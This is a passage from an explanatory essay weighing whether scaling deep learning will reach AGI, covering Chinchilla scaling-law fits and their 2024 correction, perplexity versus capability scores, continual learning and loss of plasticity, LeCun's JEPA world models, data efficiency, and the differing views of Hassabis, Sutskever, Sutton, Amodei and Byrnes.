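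The published values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. With these exponents, doubling the number of parameters cuts the error due to size by about a fifth, and doubling the text cuts the error due to data by slightly less. The table applies the formula to a model with GPT-3's dimensions and to Chinchilla, which Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their result.

| | GPT-3's dimensions | Chinchilla |
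|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 175 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens (D) | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Unavoidable error (E) | 1.690 | 1.690 |
| Error from limited size | 0.061 | 0.083 |
| Error from limited data | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Predicted loss (L) | about 2.00 | about 1.94 |

The smaller model performs better because the larger one was trained on too little text. According to the formula, even an infinitely large model trained on 300 billion tokens would only reach a loss of 1.94.

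Chinchilla also used nearly twice as much training compute as a model with GPT-3's dimensions would need, so Gopher is a fairer comparison. Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens, used about the same compute as Chinchilla. The formula predicts a loss of 1.99 for Gopher, about 0.05 higher than for Chinchilla. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, more than seven percentage points above Gopher. The 0.05 difference in predicted loss thus came with a visible difference in what the models could do.

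The 2022 formula has been superseded. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the original data points from a published chart and fitted the formula again. They found that the software that chose the original constants had stopped too early, and that rounding had made the published values worse. Their constants are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658, which change the two predictions to about 2.01 and 1.97. Chinchilla's predicted loss is still lower, but by about half as much as before.

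The correction also resolved a contradiction. The original constants implied that the best use of a training budget was about 70 tokens per parameter, but Chinchilla was trained on 20, and the new constants imply about 20. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this ratio minimises loss only for a fixed training budget, so it does not show how to build a model that will be cheap to run. A newer formula, from *Skaling* (2026), predicts better in most cases. On one collection of training runs, its error in predicting the loss of larger models was about a third of the 2022 formula's.

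These revisions haven't changed the finding that error falls smoothly as models and training sets grow, which the strong reading depends on. How much further error can fall is less certain. Chinchilla's avoidable error (everything above E) is 0.25 with the original constants and 0.16 with the new ones.

### From prediction error to ability

The formula predicts how well a model will guess the next token, but not whether the model can prove theorems or run a business. The most direct attempt to connect loss with such abilities is *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published in November 2026. The logarithm of perplexity is the loss L above. *Perplexity and Intelligence* lists the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models on text from the company's own code that was kept out of their training, so the figures can't be compared with Chinchilla's.

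GPT-3.5, which scored about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could use written-out reasoning productively. Models that scored below 0.8 had powerful new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics, and OpenAI began to get groundbreaking answers to open mathematical problems from a model at about 0.76, though nobody had built a separate mathematical component. Pachocki concluded that this one measure largely describes a "stunning" range of abilities.

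This is good evidence that better prediction brings new abilities, but it does not show which ones will come next. Pachocki acknowledged that nobody could have predicted that these abilities would appear at these values. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Yudkowsky making the point more sharply: "Not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where". Mowshowitz adds that loss and ability might move together partly because everything about the models was improving at once.

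Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered Pachocki in December with figures that separate the two. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported the figures in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. They are scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general scale of model ability.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
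| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 predict text about equally well, but o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than any of them but scores below o1 and o3. Kaplan explained that reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model's abilities without changing its pretraining loss. Pachocki had already conceded that his measure doesn't capture the gains from written-out reasoning.

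These figures refute the simple idea that prediction error determines ability. They are weaker evidence against Amodei's hypothesis, because he counted learning from reward among the objectives that can scale. Still, a forecaster who relied only on text prediction in 2023 would have missed most of the gains that followed. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while the models became much more capable.

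During that period, many commentators declared that scaling was dead. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* (2025) describes how GPT-4.5, a very large model, disappointed people and GPT-5 then used less pretraining compute. The article attributes this to two temporary causes, a shortage of chips for a much larger run at OpenAI and the discovery of cheaper ways to improve results. Researchers at Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, expected GPT-6 to resume the growth. Part of that forecast held up, since Astra was OpenAI's largest training run and used more than 100,000 graphics processors, according to Axios. Pretraining loss had also started to fall again, which Pachocki attributed mostly to long-term research and investment in compute. His explanation supports continued scaling, but it doesn't separate the effect of compute from that of new ideas.

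### Does reinforcement learning scale too?

If much of the recent progress came from reinforcement learning, the strong reading needs evidence that this training also scales. Patel told Amodei that reinforcement learning had no publicly known scaling law like the ones for text prediction.

Amodei replied that Anthropic sees the same pattern in both. He said other companies had published results in which a model's score on mathematics contests rises in proportion to the logarithm of training time, and Anthropic had found this across a wide variety of tasks. In such a pattern, if ten times as much training raises a score from 40% to 50%, reaching 60% takes another tenfold increase. The trend must eventually level off because no score can exceed 100%. A regular trend in mathematics contests also does not predict how well the model will do at anything else. Patel's complaint still has force because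 outsiders cannot check most of the data behind the trend Amodei described.

Epoch AI provides less direct public evidence. The best score on its index of model ability started to rise 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models and reinforcement learning became more important. The timing at most suggests a link, since the reasoning model o1 did not come out until that September.

A further doubt is whether reward training teaches general ability or only the tasks in the training set. Amodei expected generalisation to increase as companies trained on more kinds of tasks, as it had in text prediction. GPT-1 trained on a narrow range of literary text and generalised poorly. Generalisation began with GPT-2, which trained on a broad sample of the internet. Companies similarly began reward training with mathematics contests, moved on to programming and were now adding many other tasks.

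One weakness of the analogy is that text contains its own answers, whereas reward training needs a separate way to tell whether the model has succeeded. That is easy for a sum and difficult for a business plan or a novel. Amodei replied that models already carry abilities over from checkable tasks to others, and that even if this transfer stopped short, AI would still master everything that people can verify. Mowshowitz mostly agreed, and added that many large tasks consist of smaller parts that a machine can check. If so, more tasks are within reach than it first appears, but somebody still has to judge how well the parts fit together.

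### The Bitter Lesson

Scaling laws cover particular kinds of model over a few years. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, drew on seventy years of AI research in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) to argue more broadly that general methods that exploit computation eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge, because computation keeps getting cheaper. In his account, researchers repeatedly build their own understanding into a program, which pleases them and helps in the short term. Progress then levels off, and a breakthrough comes from the opposite approach of putting more computation into search or learning.

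Chess was one of his examples. Many researchers had tried to give programs a human understanding of the game, and were dismayed when Deep Blue beat Kasparov using massive search. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later, though learning through self-play mattered more. In a 1970s speech recognition competition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Vision researchers replaced hand-designed features, like those AlexNet's closest rival used, with networks that learn their own.

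These cases support preferring general methods, but they don't show that the right general method already exists. In speech recognition, the winners of the 1970s used hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a sequence of unseen states and estimate the probability of each sound. Sutton counts deep learning as a later step in the same direction. Someone who applied the lesson in 1990 would have been right to favor statistics and computation, but wrong to think that hidden Markov models needed only more of both.

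It is also debatable whether language models follow the lesson. Sutton wanted agents that "can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered", and a language model first learns from a vast record of what people have discovered. Sutton himself doubts that such models are the right path. Defenders of the strong reading can reply that pretraining is a general learning method, and that nobody writes the resulting knowledge into the model by hand. The new mathematics that Pachocki describes also shows that these models can now make discoveries of their own.

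Gwern's draft essay *Why Was Deep Learning a Surprise* explains why researchers took so long to accept the lesson. While computers are weak and data is scarce, a researcher can always get better results by building in prior knowledge. The most general methods therefore perform worst at first, attract little research and continue to look useless. Good techniques could have produced impressive results on the supercomputers of the time, but finding those techniques required many failed experiments that nobody would pay for. Gwern concludes that deep learning had lacked computing power far more than ideas, and that inventing convolution or backpropagation decades earlier would have changed little.

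Gwern's account helps explain the past under the strong reading, but it also makes the present harder to judge. If general methods look bad until computers are powerful enough, a better successor to today's methods might look bad now. The leading laboratories can test far more ideas than researchers could in the 1980s, so they are less likely to overlook such a method. But they test most ideas on small models first, and a method that is better only at large scale could fail that test.

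### The brain as proof

Futurists were citing the brain as evidence for neural networks long before anyone fitted a scaling law. A brain is a network of cells that send signals to one another, and experience changes the strength of their connections. Since the brain is generally intelligent, at least one kind of neural network can be, whereas nobody has seen a general intelligence made of hand-written rules.

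Gwern records the standard reply that artificial networks are a caricature of the brain and that engineers need not copy nature anyway, since planes don't flap their wings. For decades connectionists could not answer the first point because they had no results showing that the simplified version kept what mattered. They now have a good deal of evidence from vision, language, programming and mathematics that it does.

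But the brain shows only that some network with some way of learning can succeed, not that backpropagation and text prediction will produce one. People also learn from much less data. A person who took in 30,000 words a day would need nearly 100,000 years to get through Chinchilla's training text, at about three quarters of a word per token.

Amodei called this difference a puzzle but guessed that it probably doesn't matter. In his view, pretraining lies between human learning and human evolution. A language model starts with random weights, whereas a baby starts with a brain shaped by evolution, so a fair comparison would include some of the baby's ancestors' experience. He added that trained models learn well within a long context, which bears on whether they also need continual learning.

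His appeal to evolution can also support the opposite conclusion. The human genome has about three billion letters, which fit in less than a gigabyte, so a baby cannot inherit anything like the contents of trillions of words. It could inherit an efficient way of learning. In that case, the brain is evidence that AI researchers are still missing an idea. The strong reading could still be right if machines can make up for inefficient learning with more data and compute. As Moravec noted of robots, a company can copy a trained program, so it can use a learning method that would be hopeless for a single child. This reply is weakest for subjects where data is scarce and new data is slow or expensive to collect.

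### Different designs with similar results

Leaving architecture off the list makes sense if very different networks perform about equally well, and some do. In 2023 Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced Mamba, a language model that reads text in order and keeps a fixed-size running summary instead of using attention. At the sizes they tested, up to about three billion parameters, it matched or beat comparable transformers. The same year, Google DeepMind researchers found that convolutional networks, the family that includes AlexNet, could match transformers at recognising images given similar compute. If such different designs reach similar results, scale and data presumably matter more than the details of the network.

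Scaling laws suggest how this might happen. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) explores the idea that the exponents in these laws are fixed and only the coefficients vary. In the Chinchilla formula, that would mean α and β are the same for every design, while A and B differ. A better architecture would then save a constant share of the compute without changing how quickly returns diminish. The evidence is narrow, because the paper fits its constants to two families of models, Pythia and Chinchilla, both of which are transformers.

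Model design has mattered before. In their 2020 work on scaling laws, Kaplan and others found that LSTMs predicted words near the start of a passage as well as transformers did, but fell behind on later words because they made poorer use of a long context. Today's designs perform roughly equally partly because researchers stop developing those that fall far behind. Even when overall loss is equal, a model that keeps a fixed-size summary of the text can be worse than a transformer at copying a long passage exactly, because the summary can't hold all the details.

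Equal performance might also come from a limit that all these designs share. They learn by gradient descent, usually from similar data, and their weights normally stay fixed after training. If one of these features prevents some important ability, changing only the architecture will never reveal it. In the Chinchilla formula, E depends only on the text, so the losses of different models will converge as the models improve, whether or not any of them can do what a person can.

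A reasonable reply to the strong reading is that engineers do change the common features, for example by adding learning from reward, and can sometimes work around a limit without removing it. Brockman told Stratechery that two years earlier people would have said agents needed very long contexts, but that models with shorter contexts went "unreasonably far" by writing notes to themselves in a scratchpad. He doesn't think it matters whether a memory is in the weights or in a file, as long as the system learns and adapts as a user would expect. Loss curves can't show whether notes can do everything that a change in the weights can do, because that is a question about ability.

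## The view that deep learning needs a few more ideas

People who hold the middle reading doubt that notes in a file can replace learning that changes the network itself. They want to keep deep learning and add one or more large ideas. Demis Hassabis, Ilya Sutskever, Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton all argue for versions of this view, and all four helped create the methods they now consider incomplete. They disagree about what is missing and about how much of today's language models would remain once somebody found it.

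### Candidates for the missing piece

Hassabis, the co-founder and chairman of Google DeepMind, is the closest of the four to the strong reading. He told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*, that AGI might need "one or two more big breakthroughs" in areas such as continual learning, memory and long-term planning. He said scaling existing ideas might be enough, but that he would bet against it if pushed. He was sure that large pretrained models would be a key component of the final system, but unsure whether they would be the only one. The blog post *AGI, ASI, A\*I* quotes him describing DeepMind's effort as half scaling and half innovation.

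In February 2026 Hassabis added consistency to his list of unsolved problems. His example was that models win gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad but get elementary sums wrong when the question is worded a certain way (Sharma, *Current AI systems lack consistency, continual learning, says DeepMind CEO*). He then expected AGI in five to eight years (Observer, *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs*, 2026). By October he expected it in two to three years (Mint, *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*). Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* sets the new forecast beside his April list of unsolved problems, which was much the same as before. He may expect the breakthroughs soon, or now think existing methods will go further than he thought in January.

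Sutskever co-wrote the AlexNet paper, co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence. In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he called the years from 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and said that the field was returning to an age of research, this time with big computers. He doubted that a hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. He thought the basic fault was that models generalise much worse than people. He said he had ideas for fixing this but would not discuss them publicly.

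LeCun, who developed convolutional networks for reading digits, left Meta to found AMI Labs. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he considers large language models a dead end. At an event in Seoul in October 2026, he said that language "turns out to be easy" but the real world is not (*AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*, The Korea Times, 2026). He thinks AI needs a world model, an internal model that predicts how a situation will change, including in response to actions.

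Sutton complains that today's models stop learning after release. "All learning is continual," he says in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, and he finds it odd that the field needs a special term for it. He estimates that language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence.

| Researcher | What is missing | How large an advance | Place of today's language models |
|---|---|---|---|
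| Hassabis | Continual learning, memory, planning, consistency | Probably one or two big breakthroughs | A key component |
| Sutskever | A way of learning that generalises as well as people do | A new principle of training, which he has not published | Useful and still improving, but not the final design |
| LeCun | World models learned from video and other sensory data | A new training objective, with planning built around it | A dead end as a route to human-level AI |
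| Sutton | Agents that learn from their own experience and never stop | A redesign of how networks learn | About a quarter of intelligence |

LeCun and Sutton both still propose to train deep networks by gradient descent, so their views belong at the far end of the middle reading, even though they can sound like supporters of the weak reading.

### Why a released model stops learning

A company trains a language model, then serves the same fixed weights to every user. Conversations don't change those weights, so a model that a user corrects on Monday has the same weights on Tuesday.

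Within a conversation, the model can still adapt by using the text in its context window, which is the text it can process at once. For example, it can play an invented card game if given the rules. This information disappears when the session ends unless other software saves it and puts it back in the context. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) calls using a long context as a substitute for memory a "capability contortion" that becomes impractical over weeks or months. A window of one million tokens holds about 750,000 words, so a person who takes in 30,000 words a day would fill it in 25 days.

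Longer context windows also require much more computation. In a standard transformer, attention compares each token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a passage roughly quadruples the computation that attention needs. Genewein and colleagues describe two ways to avoid this. A retrieval system keeps documents outside the network and fetches the relevant ones. Designs such as Mamba don't use attention, and their computation grows only in proportion to length.

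The obvious alternative is to keep training the network on what it encounters. This can destroy what it already knows, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. A network with two weights is enough to show why. Suppose the output is

w₁ × x₁ + w₂ × x₂

and both weights equal 1. For the input (1, 1) the network gives 2, which is correct. Now it has to learn that the input (1, 0) should give 3. The second input is zero, so the slope of the error with respect to w₂ is zero, and gradient descent changes only w₁, which rises to 3. The new answer is right, but the input (1, 1) now gives 4. The weights 3 and −1 would have got both examples right. Training on the new example alone cannot find them because nothing in that example depends on w₂.

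Training on both examples together would find a solution, and engineers do the same with large models by mixing old data with new. This works when a company updates a model every few months, but it is much harder to do after every conversation, for millions of users who each need the model to learn something different. Another method, which DeepMind researchers published in 2017, estimates how much each weight mattered for earlier tasks and penalises changes to the important ones. This protects old skills but leaves less room for new ones as protected weights accumulate.

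### Networks that lose the ability to learn

A network that keeps training can also become worse at learning anything new, which is a less familiar problem than forgetting what it already learned. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia, Sutton and colleagues called this loss of plasticity in a 2024 *Nature* paper, *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*.

The first experiment split ImageNet, the image collection used in AlexNet's contest, into a long series of small tasks, each of which was to tell two kinds of object apart. The network trained on 600 pictures of each kind, was tested on 100 new pictures of each, and moved on to the next pair with its weights carried over. The pairs were about equally hard on average, so a network that kept its ability to learn should have done about as well on the 2,000th as on the first few. But accuracy fell from as much as 89% on an early pair to 77% on the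 2,000th. A network with no hidden layers is about that accurate, so the deep network had lost the advantage of its depth.

The second experiment was closer to ordinary practice. An 18-layer network learned to recognise 5 kinds of object, then 10, and so on in steps of five up to 100, and could train on pictures of all the kinds introduced so far. By the end, it was about five percentage points less accurate than a network trained from scratch on all 100. The researchers compared this loss to giving up a notable technical advance. In a third experiment, a simulated four-legged robot learned to walk while the friction of the floor changed every two million steps. Standard reinforcement learning worked at first, but then performance fell badly.

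Part of the explanation is that units stop contributing. With the function max(0, x), a unit whose sum is negative for every input always outputs zero. Its slopes are then zero too, so gradient descent cannot change its weights. The remaining weights also tend to grow large, which makes them slow to change, and different units start to respond to similar things. A new network avoids these faults because its weights are small and random.

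Continual backpropagation keeps restoring some of that variety. It adds a few steps to each ordinary update:

1. Score every hidden unit by multiplying the size of its output by the total size of its outgoing weights, and keep a running average of the result. A low score means that the unit hardly affects the layers after it.
2. Ignore units that are too new for a fair score.
3. Replace a tiny fraction of the lowest-scoring units by giving them new random incoming weights.
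4. Set the outgoing weights of each replacement to zero, so that it does not disturb the network's answers until training finds a use for it.

Continual backpropagation replaces very few units. In the largest layer of the 18-layer network, which had 512 units, it replaced about one every 200 updates. Replacing so few units kept accuracy on the ImageNet pairs from declining and avoided most of the loss in the second experiment. In the walking task, the method worked best together with a standard technique that keeps weights small, which also reduced the problem by itself. Dohare and colleagues concluded that gradient descent alone cannot sustain learning and needs a continual source of randomness.

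These experiments are good evidence that ordinary training can damage a network's ability to learn. They did not measure catastrophic forgetting, because the test on the ImageNet pairs covered only the current pair, and the network in the second experiment could revisit all its old pictures. The networks were also far smaller than language models, which developers already train in several stages without starting again.

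### Oak Lab and Amodei's reply

Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continually from their own experience. In October 2026 they told Sequoia Capital that the ideas behind continual backpropagation make catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". That claim goes well beyond the 2024 results. Replacing little-used units should damage old skills less than replacing heavily used ones, but a skill that a network needs once a year may depend on units that are little used the rest of the year.

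Their main argument for continual learning is the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator. Whatever an agent has learned is therefore an approximation that fits only some situations, and the agent must keep adjusting as it meets others. For the same reason, they consider training on machine-generated data "a big mistake". If they are right, a model will need to keep learning after training, however large the training run. But this doesn't show that the later learning must happen in the model's weights.

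Their target is a mind with a trillion parameters that keeps learning and runs on 20 watts, about what a human brain uses. A single high-end graphics card draws several hundred watts. Even a complete solution to forgetting would leave most of that gap, so reaching the target also depends on progress in hardware.

Dario Amodei doubts that continual learning is a separate obstacle. He told Patel that a trained model is already very good at learning within a context of a million tokens, and that only the cost of running longer contexts prevents their use. In his view, broad training supplies most of what a new employee would have to learn on the job, and the context supplies the rest. A programming agent, for example, can read a company's code before it starts work. He thought this might be enough for his "country of geniuses" even if nobody solved continual learning, though he expected a solution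 within a year or two.

In an earlier interview, which Khoja and Hiscott quote, he suggested that a model could update its weights while it works through a context, and he considered such ideas very close to existing ones. If he is right, the missing discovery would be a variation on ordinary training.

Amodei's reply is stronger for knowledge that people can write down, such as a client's preferences or the layout of a program, than for skills that come from practice. An experienced editor often can't state the rules behind a good cut, and an assistant who read every note the editor ever made would still be a beginner. A language model may need less practice than the assistant, because it has already learned from so much of other people's editing. The strength of the reply therefore depends on how many valuable jobs require skills that are both hard to describe and absent from the training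 data, and nobody has a good estimate of that number.

### World models

LeCun argues that the physical world is harder to predict than text. A language model chooses the next token from a fixed list of perhaps 100,000, so it can assign each one a probability. A camera panning across a room could reveal too many different pictures to list. A network that has to predict every pixel wastes effort on details such as the texture of a carpet. If its training allows only one answer, it does best by averaging the possible futures, which produces a blurry picture. LeCun told the Seoul event that next-word prediction works well for predictable sequences such as code and mathematics, but that most information in the real world is much less predictable.

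His alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which he proposed in 2022. It makes predictions about an abstract description of a scene and never has to draw the scene itself. In video, one network, the encoder, turns the visible part of a clip into a list of numbers. A second encoder does the same for the part that the first one cannot see. A third network, the predictor, then tries to work out the second list from the first:

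error = distance between the predicted description and the actual description

The encoders can leave out whatever nobody could predict, such as the movement of individual leaves, and keep what matters for the future, such as the path of a ball. But if both encoders gave the same numbers for every clip, the error would be zero and the network would have learned nothing. To prevent this, Meta's versions make the second encoder a slowly updated copy of the first. *LeJEPA*, published by Randall Balestriero and LeCun in November 2025, instead adds a penalty that forces the descriptions to spread out.

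Meta's V-JEPA 2, released in June 2025, is the main test of the idea so far. Meta trained it on more than a million hours of internet video, then used less than 62 hours of recordings from a robot arm to train a predictor of the effects of the arm's movements. The system plans by starting from a picture of the present scene and predicting the results of many possible sequences of movements. It carries out the first step of the sequence whose predicted result is closest to a picture of the goal, then plans again. Meta tested it on arms in two laboratories that did not appear in its training data. It moved a cup to a new place in 80% of attempts and a box in 65%, while a rival robot model succeeded in 15% and 10%.

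These results are useful and required little robot data, but the tasks lasted only seconds. People had to supply pictures of the intermediate steps for picking up and placing an object, and performance depended on the camera's position. When the task was only to pick up a box, the system succeeded in a quarter of attempts.

The 2026 versions improved parts of this. V-JEPA 2.1, released by Meta researchers in March, keeps more detail about where things are in a picture and raised the success rate at grasping by 20 percentage points. LeWorldModel, by LeCun and others, is a JEPA with only 15 million parameters. On simple simulated tasks, it learned directly from pixels in a few hours on a single graphics card and planned up to 48 times faster than some much larger world models. Neither system has been shown to plan over hours or days, or to have anything like the general knowledge of a language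 model. They make it plausible that predicting descriptions is an efficient way to learn about the physical world, but they don't show that AI needs to learn this way.

LeCun's evidence that deep learning needs new ideas consists mostly of things AI still can't do. He points out that no robot can do what a ten-year-old can, and that a teenager learns to drive in a few hours while no car can drive itself everywhere. Both facts are consistent with his view, but also with a shortage of robot data and of good, cheap robot hands. Sharma reports that Hassabis, who also takes world models seriously, told the February summit that he expected breakthroughs in robotics within two to three years from large pretrained models that understand vision and the physical world. If those models succeed by predicting pixels and words, LeCun will have been right about which ability was missing but wrong that it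 required a new method.

### Learning from less data

The organisers of BabyLM, a contest for training language models on child-sized amounts of text, estimate that children encounter fewer than 100 million words by age 13. A large model might train on 20 trillion tokens, or about 15 trillion words, which is at least 150,000 times as many.

LeCun thinks this comparison leaves out most of what a child learns from. The Vietnamese news site Kiến Thức's *“Bố già AI” bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh* sets out his calculation. At three bytes per token, 20 trillion tokens come to 60 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and if the eyes send the brain two megabytes a second, then

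16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes ≈ 115 terabytes

(Kiến Thức rounds this to nearly 100.) By this measure, the child has received more data than the model, but from the world instead of from text.

The calculation weakens the claim that children learn from very little, but raw bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn. Most of what the eyes send during one second repeats the second before. People blind from birth never receive those 115 terabytes, yet they grow up to speak, reason and understand cause and effect. Touch and hearing give them plenty of contact with the world at a much lower data rate. Sensory experience may well matter, but its volume can't explain why children learn so well.

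Ordinary research also closes some of the gap between the number of words that models and people learn from. The best BabyLM entries, trained on 100 million words or fewer, came close to much larger models on tests of grammar, though they learned far fewer facts, as expected from so little text. Progress in games has been uneven too. DeepMind's StarCraft program AlphaStar began by imitating 971,000 games played by people, according to the forum post *unsolved research problems on the road to agi*, whereas its earlier program AlphaZero learned chess and Go without any human games. But AlphaZero played millions of games against itself, far more than any person could play.

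Sutskever attributes models' need for so much data to weak generalisation. In the 2025 interview, he compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best in the world, while the other practises for only 100 hours and also does well. He expected the second student to have the better career, and said that today's models resemble the first, only more so. Companies collect every contest problem they can find and create more, and the resulting model excels at contests but is less reliable in ordinary work. He described a coding model that introduces a second bug when fixing the first, then brings back the first when the user complains about the second.

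Sutskever accepts that evolution gives people a head start in sight and movement, which animals have needed for hundreds of millions of years. Reading, mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared people for them, yet people learn them from few examples. He infers that people have a better general way of learning, as well as useful instincts.

Patel, paraphrasing Sutton, raised a related objection with Amodei. He said that a machine with the core of human learning would not need one specially built training environment to learn Excel and another to learn a web browser. Amodei again answered that varied training produces general ability. If Amodei is right, each new environment should help with tasks outside it, and companies should eventually need fewer environments for each new skill.

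Results since the interview count partly against Sutskever's comparison. We wouldn't expect a student who had only drilled contest questions to settle open problems, but Genewein and colleagues list several cases from 2026 of models doing so in mathematics. However, mathematics suits a learner that needs a lot of practice, because a computer can generate endless problems and check the proofs. The evidence against his argument would be stronger if models did as well where practice is scarce and computers can't check the answers.

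### Which gaps need a discovery

Tim Genewein, lead author on *From AGI to ASI*, wrote the newer of two recent lists of what deep learning still lacks. His *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026), written for the DeepMind Institute in November 2026, treats paradigm changes as one of four routes beyond AGI. According to *Что будет после AGI* (2026), a summary on the Russian technology site iXBT, he names four limits of present models: continual learning, building models of the surrounding world, decision-making, and creating fundamentally new concepts. He adds that researchers disagree on whether better versions of existing architectures can remove these limits.

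In the longer report, Genewein and colleagues wrote that there was fairly broad consensus that the present recipe would not reach human-level AGI. They sorted similar problems by how much the recipe would have to change. They classed continual learning, much longer contexts and robust decision-making as "evolutions" of it, and reserved "paradigm shift" for completely new architectures or ways of training, which might bring explicit world models or large gains in data efficiency. One of their reasons for calling something an evolution was that many researchers were already working on it with the largest models. This is a sensible guide to where progress is likely but a poor measure of how hard a problem is, because large communities can work for decades on a problem that turns out to need a new idea.

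In October 2025, Khoja and Hiscott asked what it would take to fix each of GPT-5's shortfalls on the ten-domain test, where it scored 57%. They distinguished ordinary engineering, "standard breakthroughs" comparable to the first reasoning models, and paradigm shifts comparable to the pretrained transformer. They judged that continual learning would need a standard breakthrough and that the other shortfalls would need only ordinary engineering. The table gives their evidence and what it implies.

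| Shortfall | Evidence in 2025 | Discovery or engineering? |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning about images | On part of a spatial test, GPT-4o scored 43.8%, GPT-5 70.8% and people 88.9% | Engineering, since ordinary releases were closing the gap |
| Remembering spatial layouts | GPT-4o scored 38.8% and GPT-5 59.7%, still below the average person | Engineering, for the same reason |
| Visual puzzles | Models did 15 to 40 points better when they got the same puzzle as text | Mostly engineering, because the weakness was in seeing the puzzle |
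| Hearing and speed | A small company's voice models beat those of the largest laboratories | Engineering that large companies had neglected |
| Invented facts | GPT-5 gave false answers to over 30% of difficult factual questions, and Claude models to far fewer | Engineering for most of the gap, since one company had already done much better |
| Intuitive physics | The best models did only slightly better than chance at spotting impossible events in videos | Unclear |
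| Lasting memory | GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero | Probably at least a modest discovery, unless notes and long contexts are enough |

The entry for intuitive physics is the least certain. Khoja and Hiscott expected ordinary engineering to help because general progress tends to raise many scores at once, but they had no trend to support this. An earlier version of V-JEPA had scored 98% on a simpler test of the same kind, so learning from video clearly helps with physics, but it is an open question whether it has to be LeCun's kind of learning.

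Under their scoring, a system can't qualify as AGI without continual learning. Each of the ten domains counts for a tenth of the total, so a system that scores zero on lasting memory can get at most 90%, below their 95% threshold. Khoja nevertheless gave a 50% chance that a system would pass the threshold by the end of 2028. The essay *Continual Learning* objects that such a date can't be predicted without measurable progress. Two scores of zero give a forecaster no trend to extrapolate, unlike a rise from 44% to 71%.

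Khoja and Hiscott say that a breakthrough is missing, but the size they assign to it affects which of the three readings their view fits. The first reasoning models came from applying reinforcement learning to a pretrained transformer, a much smaller advance than the transformer itself. If continual learning needs only a step of that size, Khoja and Hiscott are closer to the strong reading than to the middle one. The same could be true of Hassabis, because by "big" he might mean an advance of either size.

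Decision-making is easier to classify than most of the other items. Current agents often do badly in unfamiliar games and other settings where they must explore and recover from mistakes, but a company can build more such settings and train agents on them. That is an engineering problem unless the skill fails to carry over to new settings, which would make it the same generalization problem Sutskever describes.

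New concepts are the hardest to assess, and the ten-domain test has no category for them. Hassabis has long said that asking the right question is harder than answering it. In Dublin, he said that the mathematics people invent on the way to a famous proof is sometimes worth more than the proof (Cybernews, *Google’s AI prodigy drops major warning in Dublin*). A computer can check a proof, but it may take mathematicians years to find out whether a new concept is fruitful. Reward training therefore has little feedback to use, and a system that could already invent fruitful concepts might go unrecognised for some time.

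## The view that a different kind of system is needed

People who hold the weak reading doubt that another advance inside deep learning would be enough, but they disagree about what else AI needs. Steven Byrnes expects somebody to find a learning algorithm like the brain's. Gary Marcus and François Chollet want to combine neural networks with older ideas about symbols and programs.

### A learning algorithm like the brain's

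Byrnes, a physicist by training, researches AI safety at the Astera Institute. In a 2025 essay he predicted that LLMs would never reach superintelligence, whatever data, further training or surrounding software people added. His argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, is largely one uniform learning algorithm. It has about 100 million similar units, each with roughly six layers of cells, and its connections start out random.
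2. The genome is too small to specify much knowledge. People have about 25,000 genes, which must also describe hair follicles and the rest of the body.
3. The same brain design went from farming to rockets without modification, though neither had much to do with life on the African savannah.
4. LLMs draw most of their power from imitating human text. This makes them capable quickly but gives them a natural ceiling, which is what people already know.
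5. A more powerful learning algorithm therefore remains to be found.

Byrnes calls this undiscovered algorithm a "simple(ish) core of intelligence". The first three premises make it plausible that some compact way of learning can produce a scientist. The third is weaker than it looks, because getting from farming to rockets took billions of people some 10,000 years, with each generation building on what earlier ones had taught or written down. That accumulated knowledge, which LLMs also learn from, explains some of the progress.

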